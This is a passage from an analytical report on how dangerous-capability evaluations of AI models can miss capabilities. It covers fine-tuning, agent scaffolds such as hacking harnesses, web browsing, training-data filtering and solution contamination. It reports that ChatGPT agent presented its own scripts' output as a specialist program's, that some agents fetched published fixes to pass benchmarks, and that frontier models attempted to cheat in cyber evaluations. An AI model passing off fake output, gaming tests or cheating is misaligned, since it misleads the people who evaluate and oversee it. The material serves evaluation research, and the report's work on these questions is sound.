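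METR's remaining criticism was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgment. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said that "internal pre-registered thresholds" existed for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can see how far fine-tuning moved each score, but without the thresholds they can't tell how much further it would have had to move to change the decision. This makes it difficult for them to judge whether the fine-tuning was inert.

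METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR removed one reference to the confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but states that its conclusions did not change. It also describes a possible case that the study didn't cover, in which a biology start-up retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights. Others could then start from a more capable model than they had the resources to make.

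### Current practice

OpenAI has not usually gone this far, although it once planned to. The first version of its policy involved fine-tuning models for dangerous capabilities before testing them, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Greenblatt and colleagues reported in 2024 that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to use fine-tuning in their evaluations.

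A former OpenAI employee complains in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that developers still don't test versions trained for a specific dangerous task, and so underestimate the risk. The former employee says that only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and that there was little public evidence it was doing so. A reader who helped start dangerous capability testing in 2022 replied that they had warned colleagues it would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of it. Everyone had agreed, the reader said, but fine-tuning was still not the norm nearly three years later. Another reader objected that nobody can test a model's most capable version at release because nobody has created it yet. The former employee accepted this but answered that companies sometimes already have specialised versions and don't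 seem to test those either.

Reviews of developers' published results support the complaint. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists some developers that tested a helpful-only model but reported no task-specific fine-tuning, and others for which the institute found no tests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that companies rarely test a model both with and without its safety measures, which makes it hard to see what those measures changed.

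Two system cards from September 2026 suggest that testing without safety training has become more established than training for the task. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used scaffolding and prompting "where relevant" and again warned that fine-tuning could bring out more. It also ran a helpful-only version on three new tests for the Critical threshold in biology:

| What the model had to predict | Astra | Helpful-only version | Indicative threshold |
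|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to a protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Which animals' cells a virus can enter | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version did worse on one test and better on two, and neither version came close to a threshold. Safety training therefore seems to have been inert on these tests, unlike on the laboratory-knowledge test, where Astra refused so often. The score was closer to the threshold on a fourth test, on designing viral shells for gene therapy, at 0.528 against 0.600. OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is below Critical in biology assumes that training for the task would not close gaps like this one. The conclusion also depends partly on OpenAI's security, because an attacker would have to steal Astra's weights before training it freely. OpenAI has kept the weights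 private and encrypts its saved copies.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model from different points in training, including an earlier helpful-only one. Its summary of methods for biological and chemical risks lists expert red teaming, trials of how much the model helps people, and automated tests, but not training the model on the tasks.

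The helpful-only snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed, and the experts who used it found that it gave overoptimistic plans, guessed at figures and rarely produced new ideas. Anthropic saw some of these faults in Mythos 5.1 too, but thinks they may be worse in the helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic also cites weak ideas and poor calibration as reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below its higher biological threshold, which a model reaches if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. The snapshot's faults may therefore have made Mythos 5.1 look safer than it is. Anthropic doesn't think the refusals and underperformance significantly affected its conclusions, and it ran the automated tests for that threshold on the final version, which provides a partial check.

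Developers have some good reasons not to fine-tune for every test. If a developer already treats a model as above a threshold and has applied the safeguards, a higher score can't change that decision. Anthropic takes this view of its lower biological threshold, and OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology. But fine-tuning could matter for the next threshold up, which both companies concluded their models had not reached. Anthropic also says it may skip demanding investigations of models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment.

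Cost is another reason. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, which criticizes the developers, concedes that better elicitation is more expensive than better reporting. The adversary in the gpt-oss study had a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and a developer would also need specialists to assemble data for each danger.

That expense would be hard to justify if fine-tuning added little to a well-trained model. METR suspected this, but barely tested fine-tuning for a specific task. OpenAI found this in cybersecurity, but its result comes from one model that was weaker than its best at the time. Neither experiment shows how much task-specific fine-tuning would add to a model like Astra.

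## Agent scaffolds

Fine-tuning requires a model's weights or its developer's cooperation, but anyone who pays for direct access can write a new scaffold. People also publish scaffolds that others can download and use with many models. An evaluator who tests a model in only one scaffold therefore has to assume that no other scaffold would have changed the conclusion. Researchers have tested this assumption by changing the scaffold while keeping the model fixed. In one experiment the score nearly doubled, while in another it changed about as much as it did when the researchers reran the same scaffold.

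### One turn of an agent's work

Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, built a simple scaffold for hacking websites. One turn goes like this:

1. The scaffold puts together a text for the model, containing its instructions, a description of its tools, the address of the target website and a record of the previous turns.
2. The model replies with a command or a short Python program, and its reason for wanting to run it.
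3. The scaffold runs the command and captures the output, such as the source of a web page or an error message.
4. The scaffold adds the command and the output to the record.
5. The scaffold stops if the model has found the hidden string that proves success, has given up, or has used all 50 turns. Otherwise, the next turn begins.

The model's only memory of earlier turns is the record in step 1, which grows with each turn and may eventually exceed the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes how three programming scaffolds deal with this. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line, and the attempt ends when the window is full. Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode instead compact the record by shortening or summarising older parts, so the model can keep working. They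 also supply special tools for searching and editing files, and much longer instructions. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every turn, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

More elaborate scaffolds divide the work among sub-agents, each with its own instructions. In the most complex version that Bouchari and colleagues built, one sub-agent explores the website and another writes a plan of attack. A third carries out the plan, and a fourth scores each action before it runs and can send it back for improvement up to three times. Triframe, one of METR's two standard scaffolds, uses sub-agents in every turn. An adviser suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, several raters compare them, and the scaffold runs only the highest-rated action. METR's other scaffold, ReAct, is a simple loop like the one above.

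### GPT-5 on XBOW's platform

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it judged the model below its High threshold in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, did about as well as the older o3 on more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden string. Without hints, it solved none of five attack scenarios on emulated networks in 30 attempts at each. OpenAI warned that additional scaffolding could substantially improve these results.

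Eight days later, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* that GPT-5 was far better than any model their company had used. XBOW sells an automated platform that searches its customers' systems for security flaws. With GPT-5, the platform's pass rate on internal benchmarks rose from 55% to 79%, and it broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the same amount of time. In a single run, it found 70% of the flaws the previous set-up had found, whereas the previous set-up found only 23% of the flaws found with GPT-5. De Moor and Ziegler credit the platform for these results. It has tools designed for language models, agents that specialise in different kinds of flaw, and a central coordinator that directs them.

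These figures don't measure what the platform added. XBOW kept the platform from its previous set-up and replaced a combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models with GPT-5. To measure the platform's effect, it would have had to run GPT-5 on the same targets in a simpler scaffold. The two companies also measured different things, because OpenAI used prepared challenges and emulated networks while XBOW's most striking results came from live websites. XBOW has a commercial interest in the conclusion that a model needs a good platform.

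GPT-5 looked no better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests, but it looked like a large advance on XBOW's platform. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, also tested gpt-5-thinking before release, with 50 turns per challenge and its own elicitation techniques. The model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Several of the challenges it solved were ones that o3 had failed. OpenAI's own tests therefore probably understated the improvement. Another sign of this in the system card is that the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini did noticeably better on the emulated networks. OpenAI says this is likely because the larger model typically stopped sooner.

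But Irregular agreed with OpenAI's decision in substance. It concluded that gpt-5-thinking would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker and could not automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. In its summary of the work, Irregular wrote that the model was smarter than earlier ones but not dependable, and that it sometimes identified the right approach and then failed to follow it. That November, *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had beaten 93% of the human competitors in one of the year's hardest hacking contests. This suggests that OpenAI's description of the model's abilities was too modest, though a contest ranking doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed. XBOW's result is good evidence that OpenAI's tests missed something about GPT-5, but weak evidence that the missing component was the scaffold, or that the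 scaffold would have taken GPT-5 past the High threshold.

### CORE-Bench and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

CORE-Bench provides a cleaner comparison, since the model and the tasks stayed the same. It tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, and it belongs to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents. The HAL team had built a standard scaffold for it, called CORE-Agent, so that it could compare models on equal terms. Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that Claude Opus 4.5 did much better in Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* gives the results of the team's check, before any correction of the grading:

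| Model | Score in CORE-Agent | Score in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | Almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The headline score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code was 95%, but the last 17 points came from fixing the benchmark. The automatic grader had rejected correct answers on eight tasks, for reasons such as tiny rounding differences, and a ninth task had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. The scaffold therefore raised the score by 36 points, from 42% to 78%. Few of the grading faults were apparent when the best agents scored about 20%, because those agents rarely got far enough to trigger them.

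With the CORE-Agent scaffold, Opus 4.5 scored 9 points below the older Opus 4.1. An evaluator who kept the scaffold fixed to compare the models fairly would have concluded that the newer one was worse at this work. The HAL team was unsure what caused the lower score, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

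In 2026, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues looked for similar effects across 18 models and eight benchmarks on the HAL leaderboard. HAL records accuracy and cost, and typically runs each model in both a benchmark-specific scaffold and a general-purpose one. In the strongest cases, switching to the benchmark-specific scaffold achieved the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate elsewhere that progress in models cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so such a switch would be worth roughly two years of progress. In the 2026 study, they also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did, after controlling for benchmark and cost.

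The benefit of a specialist scaffold often depended on the model. On a benchmark of data-driven scientific work, the specialist scaffold made every model cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, it improved some models and made others worse. Gundlach and colleagues caution that their results depend on the general-purpose scaffold they used as a baseline, in which a model takes every action by writing Python code. A weaker baseline would have made the specialist scaffolds look even better. The specialist scaffolds may also be too closely tailored to their benchmarks to work as well on other tasks.

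A second analysis of the leaderboard, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026), applied a different statistical method to nearly 30,000 attempts at individual tasks. It gave about even odds on whether overall scores varied more between models or between scaffolds, but an 84% probability that scaffolds differed more than models in *which* tasks they helped to solve. Two scaffolds can have the same average score but succeed on different tasks, which matters in a dangerous capability evaluation if only one of them succeeds on the dangerous task.

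### Comparisons that found little difference

In a February 2026 METR test, the scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI have put so much work into did not clearly beat simpler ones, although the CORE-Bench result suggests they should have done so easily. The test used tasks that run from start to finish without human help, and it measured each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. METR compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex with the same model in Triframe. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it was probably a little worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

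METR read the transcripts of tasks on which the products had done much worse, found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. It also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed its result. Judging by the transcripts, the products may have had no advantage because companies design them for use with a person who checks in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed its four-step plan, identified the solution as poor, and still submitted it.

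METR concluded that the choice of scaffold doesn't make a *huge* difference, but it thought better prompting could bring moderate gains. It also thought a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might do much better in that scaffold, though it doubted this would more than double the time horizon. A gain of that size could still matter for a model close to a threshold.

In nearly every study of this kind, a model can pass a task in one scaffold and fail it in another purely by chance, because agents don't behave identically each time. To allow for this, Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard software-repair tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of the tasks in a typical comparison, the same share as repeating a run in the same scaffold. Changing the model altered 26%.

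No scaffold was consistently the best. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, which four of the models attempted, Liu and Han ruled out a difference of more than 5 percentage points in eight of twelve comparisons. Averaged over those four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though one sends about twenty times as much standing text as the other. Liu and Han also looked for tasks on which one scaffold reliably did better. With two of the models, they found 12 cases in which the same pair of scaffolds got different results on a task in both rounds of runs. The same scaffold did better both times in five of these cases, and the order reversed in the other seven.

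Some pairings of model and scaffold were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on the larger set. A small design difference probably caused the gap. When a reply reaches the maximum length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. OpenCode lost 33 attempts this way, and Claude Code lost one. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks in two separate runs, although the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set. So a scaffold that seems inert with one model can affect scores with another, and the average does not show which pairings will be exceptions.

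Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, reached a similar conclusion with two other models and 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points across their three scaffolds, and only the largest gap was of borderline statistical significance. Token use differed far more, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as a scaffold called Goose. The scaffolds also failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when the model was stuck, OpenCode more often ran out of time, and the third, OpenHands, sometimes submitted plausible but wrong answers.

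### Why the studies disagree

Chance explains some of the large effects in the literature. Most comparisons run each model only once in each scaffold, and Liu and Han cite research in which scores varied by up to 6 points across ten repeats of the same set-up. In their own tests of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, which would have counted as a significant difference if that had been the only run. But chance can't plausibly explain the 36-point difference on CORE-Bench, which is about 16 of the 45 tasks.

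Small tests can also hide real effects. Two runs on Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks disagreed on about six of them. If all six favoured the same scaffold, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance would be

2 × (1/2)^6 ≈ 3%,

which just meets the usual 5% standard for significance. With five tasks it would be about 6%, which doesn't. Liu and Han calculate that a test of this size would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. A finding of "no significant difference" on a few dozen tasks is therefore poor support for an assumption of inertness.

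Some scaffolds score badly because researchers have not connected them to the benchmark properly. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. In a dangerous capability evaluation, the lower score would be a false negative, because an attacker who connects the scaffold properly will get the higher one.

The choice of scaffolds to compare probably matters most. Opus 4.5 gained 36 points from Claude Code on CORE-Bench and nothing measurable on METR's tasks. If Anthropic's tuning of the model for Claude Code fully explained the gain, Opus 4.5 should have improved on both. The tasks differed, but so did the scaffold each team compared with Claude Code. METR used a loop that already suited the model, whereas the HAL team used a scaffold that may have held it back. HAL's general-purpose scaffold can also be a poor fit. In *Stop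 Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite HAL results for a small set of software-repair tasks on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in a specialist scaffold and 34% in the general one. They argue that the scaffold often matters more than the model on long tasks.

The evidence better supports the narrower claim that switching from an unsuitable scaffold to a suitable one can greatly change a score, while switching between two suitable ones usually changes it little. A suitable scaffold can be simple, as mini-SWE-agent's results show. An evaluator with only one score can't tell whether the scaffold that produced it was suitable.

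Studies also disagree because they measure different outcomes. Gundlach and colleagues' hundredfold effect is a difference in price at equal accuracy, and Vats and Golev's fortyfold effect is a difference in tokens. Neither means that a scaffold lets a model do more with unlimited money. With a fixed budget, however, an economical scaffold allows more attempts, and a wasteful one may use up the budget before the model has finished.

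Finally, the right scaffold changes as models improve. *Cochise* (2026), which presents a scaffold for automated penetration testing, describes how researchers in that field replaced complex early designs with simpler ones as models became more capable. Smaller models still seem to benefit from more structure. Similarly, one of the HAL team's explanations for CORE-Bench is that instructions written for weaker models held back a stronger one. Training can also make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on one scaffold's transcripts lost as much as 29 points in another. In their own tests, Claude Opus 5.5 showed no such dependence on Claude Code. It solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hard tasks there, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

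### Evidence from dangerous tasks

Most of these experiments used ordinary programming or research tasks. Vats and Golev included six security tasks, with success rates from 8% to 17%, but six tasks are too few to compare scaffolds. No study here varied the scaffold on tasks related to biological weapons. The evidence on dangerous capabilities comes mainly from hacking tasks, with a little from AI research.

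Bouchari and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on hacking. They gave GPT-5 30 website challenges that XBOW had published without solutions, and ran it three times on each in scaffolds of increasing complexity:

| Scaffold | Challenges solved at least once | Successful runs out of 90 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 19 | 45 | $0.90 |
| With a sub-agent that checks each action | 19 | 50 | $0.64 |
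| With planning as well | 19 | 53 | $0.59 |

Planning and checking made GPT-5 more reliable and cheaper, but did not increase the number of challenges it could solve. These components were inert on this test for an attacker who can retry unnoticed, but raised the chance of success from 50% to 59% for one who gets only one attempt. Without a plan, the model tended to try plausible but irrelevant approaches. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 also solved 19 challenges, with one attempt at each, and struggled with the same kinds of flaw. The model mattered more than the scaffold, since the older GPT-4.1 solved only nine challenges in the simple loop.

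Combining scaffolds may achieve more than improving one. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) reports an experiment with one small model and 33 hacking challenges. The best scaffold solved 15, four scaffolds between them solved 17, and a system that let different scaffolds share findings solved 19. But using four scaffolds also gives the model four attempts at each challenge. If repeating a run changed as many outcomes here as in Liu and Han's experiment, it would alter about four of the 33, so extra attempts with the best scaffold might have found the two additional solutions. The gain from sharing is more interesting, but a lead of four challenges over the best single scaffold is not large either.

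Scaffolding made a much larger difference in a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen, which scored 18 models on breaking into a network. Claude Sonnet 5 came fifteenth, with 13 points. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, Booz Allen then gave Sonnet 5 an attack harness, which connects a model to hacking tools and keeps it on task. With the harness, Sonnet 5 rivalled Anthropic's Mythos, which had topped the original ranking with 67 points more than Sonnet 5. An evaluator who relied on the first score would have badly underestimated what an attacker could do with Sonnet 5. This is the clearest reported failure of the assumption on a dangerous task. As on CORE-Bench, the harness supplied something the original set-up lacked, so the result isn't evidence that two well-equipped attack harnesses would differ as much.

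Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, also saw a large change, but they had altered several components at once. In an earlier trial, people with AI assistance had almost never solved RAND's harder hacking challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code with newer models, which solved each one in under an hour with little guidance. The newer models ran in an agent scaffold and did most of the work themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the scaffold alone.

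Some evaluators have already changed their practice. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives "best-harness" success rates for its hardest tests, meaning the rates achieved with the most successful scaffold, the one an attacker would choose.

For AI research, which matters to OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement, the choice among established scaffolds seems to make little difference. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) compared Claude Code, OpenCode and the developers' own scaffolds on 36 tasks, such as speeding up software and training models. Each task took up to 12 hours and was scored from 0 to 1. Changing the scaffold moved the overall score by at most 0.035 when each model's best result in three attempts was counted. Average results moved by up to 0.055, so the scaffold again affected models' reliability more than their best performance.

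Li and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.8 improve a scaffold automatically. Claude studied another model's work on three tasks and revised the scaffold four times, adding rules such as restoring the best version before finishing. The average score rose by 0.12 on those three tasks and by 0.06 on others of the same kind, but did not clearly rise on unrelated tasks. An evaluator who tested the improved scaffold only on unrelated tasks would have called the changes inert. Someone who cared about only one kind of task could tune a scaffold for it in the same way, and wouldn't need it to work on others.

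## Tools, retrieval and the test environment

A scaffold can fetch web pages for a model only if the evaluator allows network access, and it can run a program only if a working copy is installed on the test machine. An evaluator who turns off web access assumes that the web would not have changed the decision, while one who leaves it on assumes that the model will find nothing there that a real attacker couldn't. Both assumptions have been wrong, the first mainly in biology and the second mainly in programming and hacking tests.

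### How a tool call works

Before the model starts work, the scaffold describes each tool to it, including the tool's name and the inputs it needs. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as the word "search" followed by a query, and the scaffold adds the results to the record as it would the output of any other command. Searching the web usually takes at least two requests, because the first returns only titles and short extracts, and the model must then request a particular page.

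A retrieved page sits in the context window alongside the user's instructions and can influence every word the model writes afterwards. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so the model loses the information once the scaffold removes the page from the context window. Evaluators can still find the page in the transcript, the log of the whole run. According to AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a transcript contains the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and the tools' outputs.

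A search engine supplies knowledge that the model lacks. A command line lets the model act and check its work, because it can run a program it has just written, read the error message and try again. Checking matters most on long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes all ten with probability

0.9^10 ≈ 35%.

If a tool exposes each mistake and the model gets one more try at the same odds, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and the whole task succeeds with probability

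0.99^10 ≈ 90%.

An evaluator who has no search tool can imitate one by pasting the relevant text into the prompt, but pasted text can't replace a tool that lets the model run its own program to see whether it works. In practice the two kinds of tool overlap, because a model with a command line and an open network can download web pages, even if the evaluator provided the command line only for running code.

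### What browsing added to ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It combined a new model from the same family as o3 with a web browser, a command line with limited network access, and connections to outside data such as a user's Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company treated the agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, which for biology means it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but earlier models had already come close to the threshold, and OpenAI reasoned that several seemingly minor improvements could together carry a model across it.

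The biology results were mixed:

| Test | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | Above 20% in every category, as was o3 with browsing |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (350 questions) | No better than earlier models, though all of them beat the human average of 40% |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures (108 questions) | Best of the models, but below the median expert's 42% |
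| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | Above 63%, the 80th percentile of experts, but below their consensus score of 80% |
| SecureBio's hard virology questions (15) | Failed them, as o3 usually does |
| SecureBio's literature-search questions (10) | 4 right, against an average of 1.5 for o3 |

SecureBio concluded that the agent performed at roughly o3's level, except on tasks that required finding and combining several sources, where it did better. SecureBio thought this ability would be particularly useful to a malicious user. The literature-search questions are the clearest example, but there were only ten, and SecureBio had picked ones that o3 usually got wrong, which tends to exaggerate the difference. If the agent had had o3's 15% chance on each question, it would still have got four or more right about 5% of the time. Some improvement is likely, but its size is very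 uncertain.

We can't attribute the improvement to browsing alone, because the model, the scaffold and the tools all changed at once. A clean comparison would run o3 with the agent's tools, and the agent without them, on the same questions. The system card has partial substitutes. On hacking challenges without browsing, the agent did about as well as o3, which suggests that the new model alone was not much stronger, at least at hacking. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, both systems could browse, and the agent scored 91.4% against o3's 95.4%, though OpenAI found that the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible mistakes in the answer key. On the test of practical knowledge, OpenAI reports that browsing improved results somewhat. Those questions were unpublished, so the models could not simply have looked up the answers.

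Browsing is therefore the most likely source of the gains in biology. But OpenAI had built the agent for long, multi-step research, and o3 might not have used the same browser as effectively. The gains may have required both the browser and the agent's skill in using it.

During SecureBio's assessment, a model that had tools stopped using them. At first the agent worked through long chains of searches, reasoning and code, but during two tests, on human pathogens and on molecular biology, it began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds. On those questions it scored below o3. SecureBio noticed the change because its staff were working with the agent by hand. An evaluator who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that the tools added nothing.

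A tool can also fail because of the machine it runs on. SecureBio asked the agent to use specialist design software, which the agent could not install or run. The agent instead wrote its own scripts and presented their output as the software's. This is some evidence about the agent's honesty, but little about what it could do for a user who had installed the software properly.

OpenAI's hacking tests measured the effect of supplied knowledge more directly. The company ran the models on emulated networks with no help, with a rough plan, and with part of the code for a solution. No model succeeded unaided or with the plan. With the partial code, o3, o4-mini and ChatGPT agent all succeeded most of the time, even without browsing. If such code were available online, a test without web access would greatly underestimate what the models could do. But a model that succeeds only after someone has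 written part of the attack for it may add little to what that person could already do.

### Browsing in the gpt-oss study

The browser was one of the main reasons OpenAI's fine-tuned version of gpt-oss scored higher in biology. Wallace and colleagues included it because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing "substantially improves" results on biological risk evaluations.

In cybersecurity, browsing hardly helped. Even after training with a browser, the model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. OpenAI had o3 list every site with a solution to any of the challenges, then blocked those sites, any page that contained the answer, and most pages that named the challenge. The 4% therefore reflects general help from the web rather than copied solutions.

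It is reasonable to call the browser inert for gpt-oss on these challenges, but harder to say the same of hacking in general. The model's general skills were weak, so it was unlikely to benefit much from anything it read. The challenges were also puzzles built for a competition, whereas a real company uses commercial software whose manuals and reports of past flaws are on the web.

### Models that never learned the hazardous facts

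If browsing gives a model facts, a developer might hope to keep the model safe by leaving hazardous facts out of its training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch. One learned from ordinary text, and the others from text with documents related to hazardous biology removed. The strictest filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main training text. A milder version used a second model to decide which of the flagged documents to discard from the final stage of training. The researchers measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

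The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous topics and did as well as before on unrelated ones. They also substantially resisted fine-tuning when O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Other researchers had needed no more than several hundred steps to undo safeguards added after training. Unlike the password-locked models, which still had their hidden skills, the filtered models had never acquired the knowledge.

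But the filtered models could use the missing information when it appeared in their context, as it would if a search tool fetched it. An evaluator who tests such a model without retrieval might get poor answers, fine-tune it to make sure it isn't hiding anything, get poor answers again, and conclude that the model is safe because it lacks the capability. Both tests measure only what the weights contain, though, and a user could supply the missing information by connecting the model to a search engine.

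O'Brien and colleagues also tried circuit breaking, a form of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics. It gave some protection against information supplied in the context, which made it a useful complement to filtering. But none of the defences they tested, even in combination, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and retrieval. An evaluator who tested fine-tuning and retrieval separately could have approved a model that failed against the two together.

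These were small models answering multiple-choice questions. Answering a question about a passage that contains the answer mostly tests reading and doesn't show that a model could plan or carry out anything dangerous. As with the controller's manual, the danger also depends on how much the model adds to what a person could do with the same text, for example by finding scattered sources and explaining them. SecureBio saw some of this ability in ChatGPT agent, which was better than earlier models at accurately citing obscure publications.

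OpenAI also filtered the training text of gpt-oss, and it tested the model with a browser. Its conclusion about biology therefore did not depend on assuming that retrieval was inert.

### Agents that looked up the answers

Web access can also make a model look more capable than it is. Many programming benchmarks use real bugs that a project's programmers have since fixed, so the solution is often public. In early runs of Liu and Han's scaffold comparison, when the models still had web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 trials (71%), and then edited a file in all but two of those trials. Claude models fetched the fix in only 4 of 445 trials.

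Of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials that fetched the fix, 96% passed. Of those that never used the network, 71% passed (by coincidence, the same figure as the share that fetched it). If every trial would have passed 71% of the time without the web, looking up the fix raised these models' overall pass rate by about

0.71 × (96 − 71) ≈ 18 percentage points.

The real effect could be larger or smaller, because models may be more likely to search when a task is hard, or when its fix is easy to find. Either way, the same open network would have helped DeepSeek and Qwen far more than Claude, distorting the comparison between them. Liu and Han had relied on the prompt to keep the models offline. They discarded the pass rates from all runs with web access and blocked the network from then on.

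The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this problem solution contamination, which it defines as solving a task with information beyond what the evaluator intended and what would be available in the setting the test represents. In 2025, CAISI used a language model to search its old transcripts for examples and had people confirm the ones it found. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, GPT-5 had solved a challenge with an online answer or walkthrough three times, and o3 once. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that Liu and Han used, o3 had done something similar on 2 of 498 tasks, and the other models CAISI checked on none. CAISI had left the network open so that agents could install the software they needed.

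CAISI counted only lookups that led to a successful solution, and its search tool may have missed some, but these limitations can't plausibly explain the whole difference between 2 tasks in 498 and 312 trials in 439. The models and scaffolds also differed. An evaluator who read CAISI's results in 2025 could reasonably have treated web access as almost inert on this benchmark, but would have been badly wrong about the models that Liu and Han tested in 2026.

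More capable models don't seem to be consistently worse in this respect. NIST, the agency that hosts CAISI, cites an experiment in which more capable models generally cheated more when given impossible versions of benchmark tasks. But AISI found no clear link in its own tests, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Rates of attempted cheating in its cyber evaluations ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and AISI thinks these rates depend heavily on how the developer trained the model. AISI uses "cheating" without implying that a model meant to deceive anyone. Liu and Han's results fit AISI's finding better, since the Claude models included the strongest in their study and rarely looked up a fix.

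A small amount of contamination can matter if a score is close to a human benchmark. OpenAI originally reported that o3, with browsing and without safety training, scored 43% at finding errors in laboratory procedures, just above the median expert's 42%. After OpenAI did more to remove contamination, o3's score fell, and none of the models in the comparison reached the median expert's score.

Whether looking up a published solution inflates a model's score depends on what the evaluator wants to know. It does if the evaluator is testing whether the model can find a way into software that nobody has broken before, because a real attacker would have no solution to look up. But if the concern is that a novice could use the model to exploit a flaw that is already public, finding the published description is part of the dangerous capability being tested.

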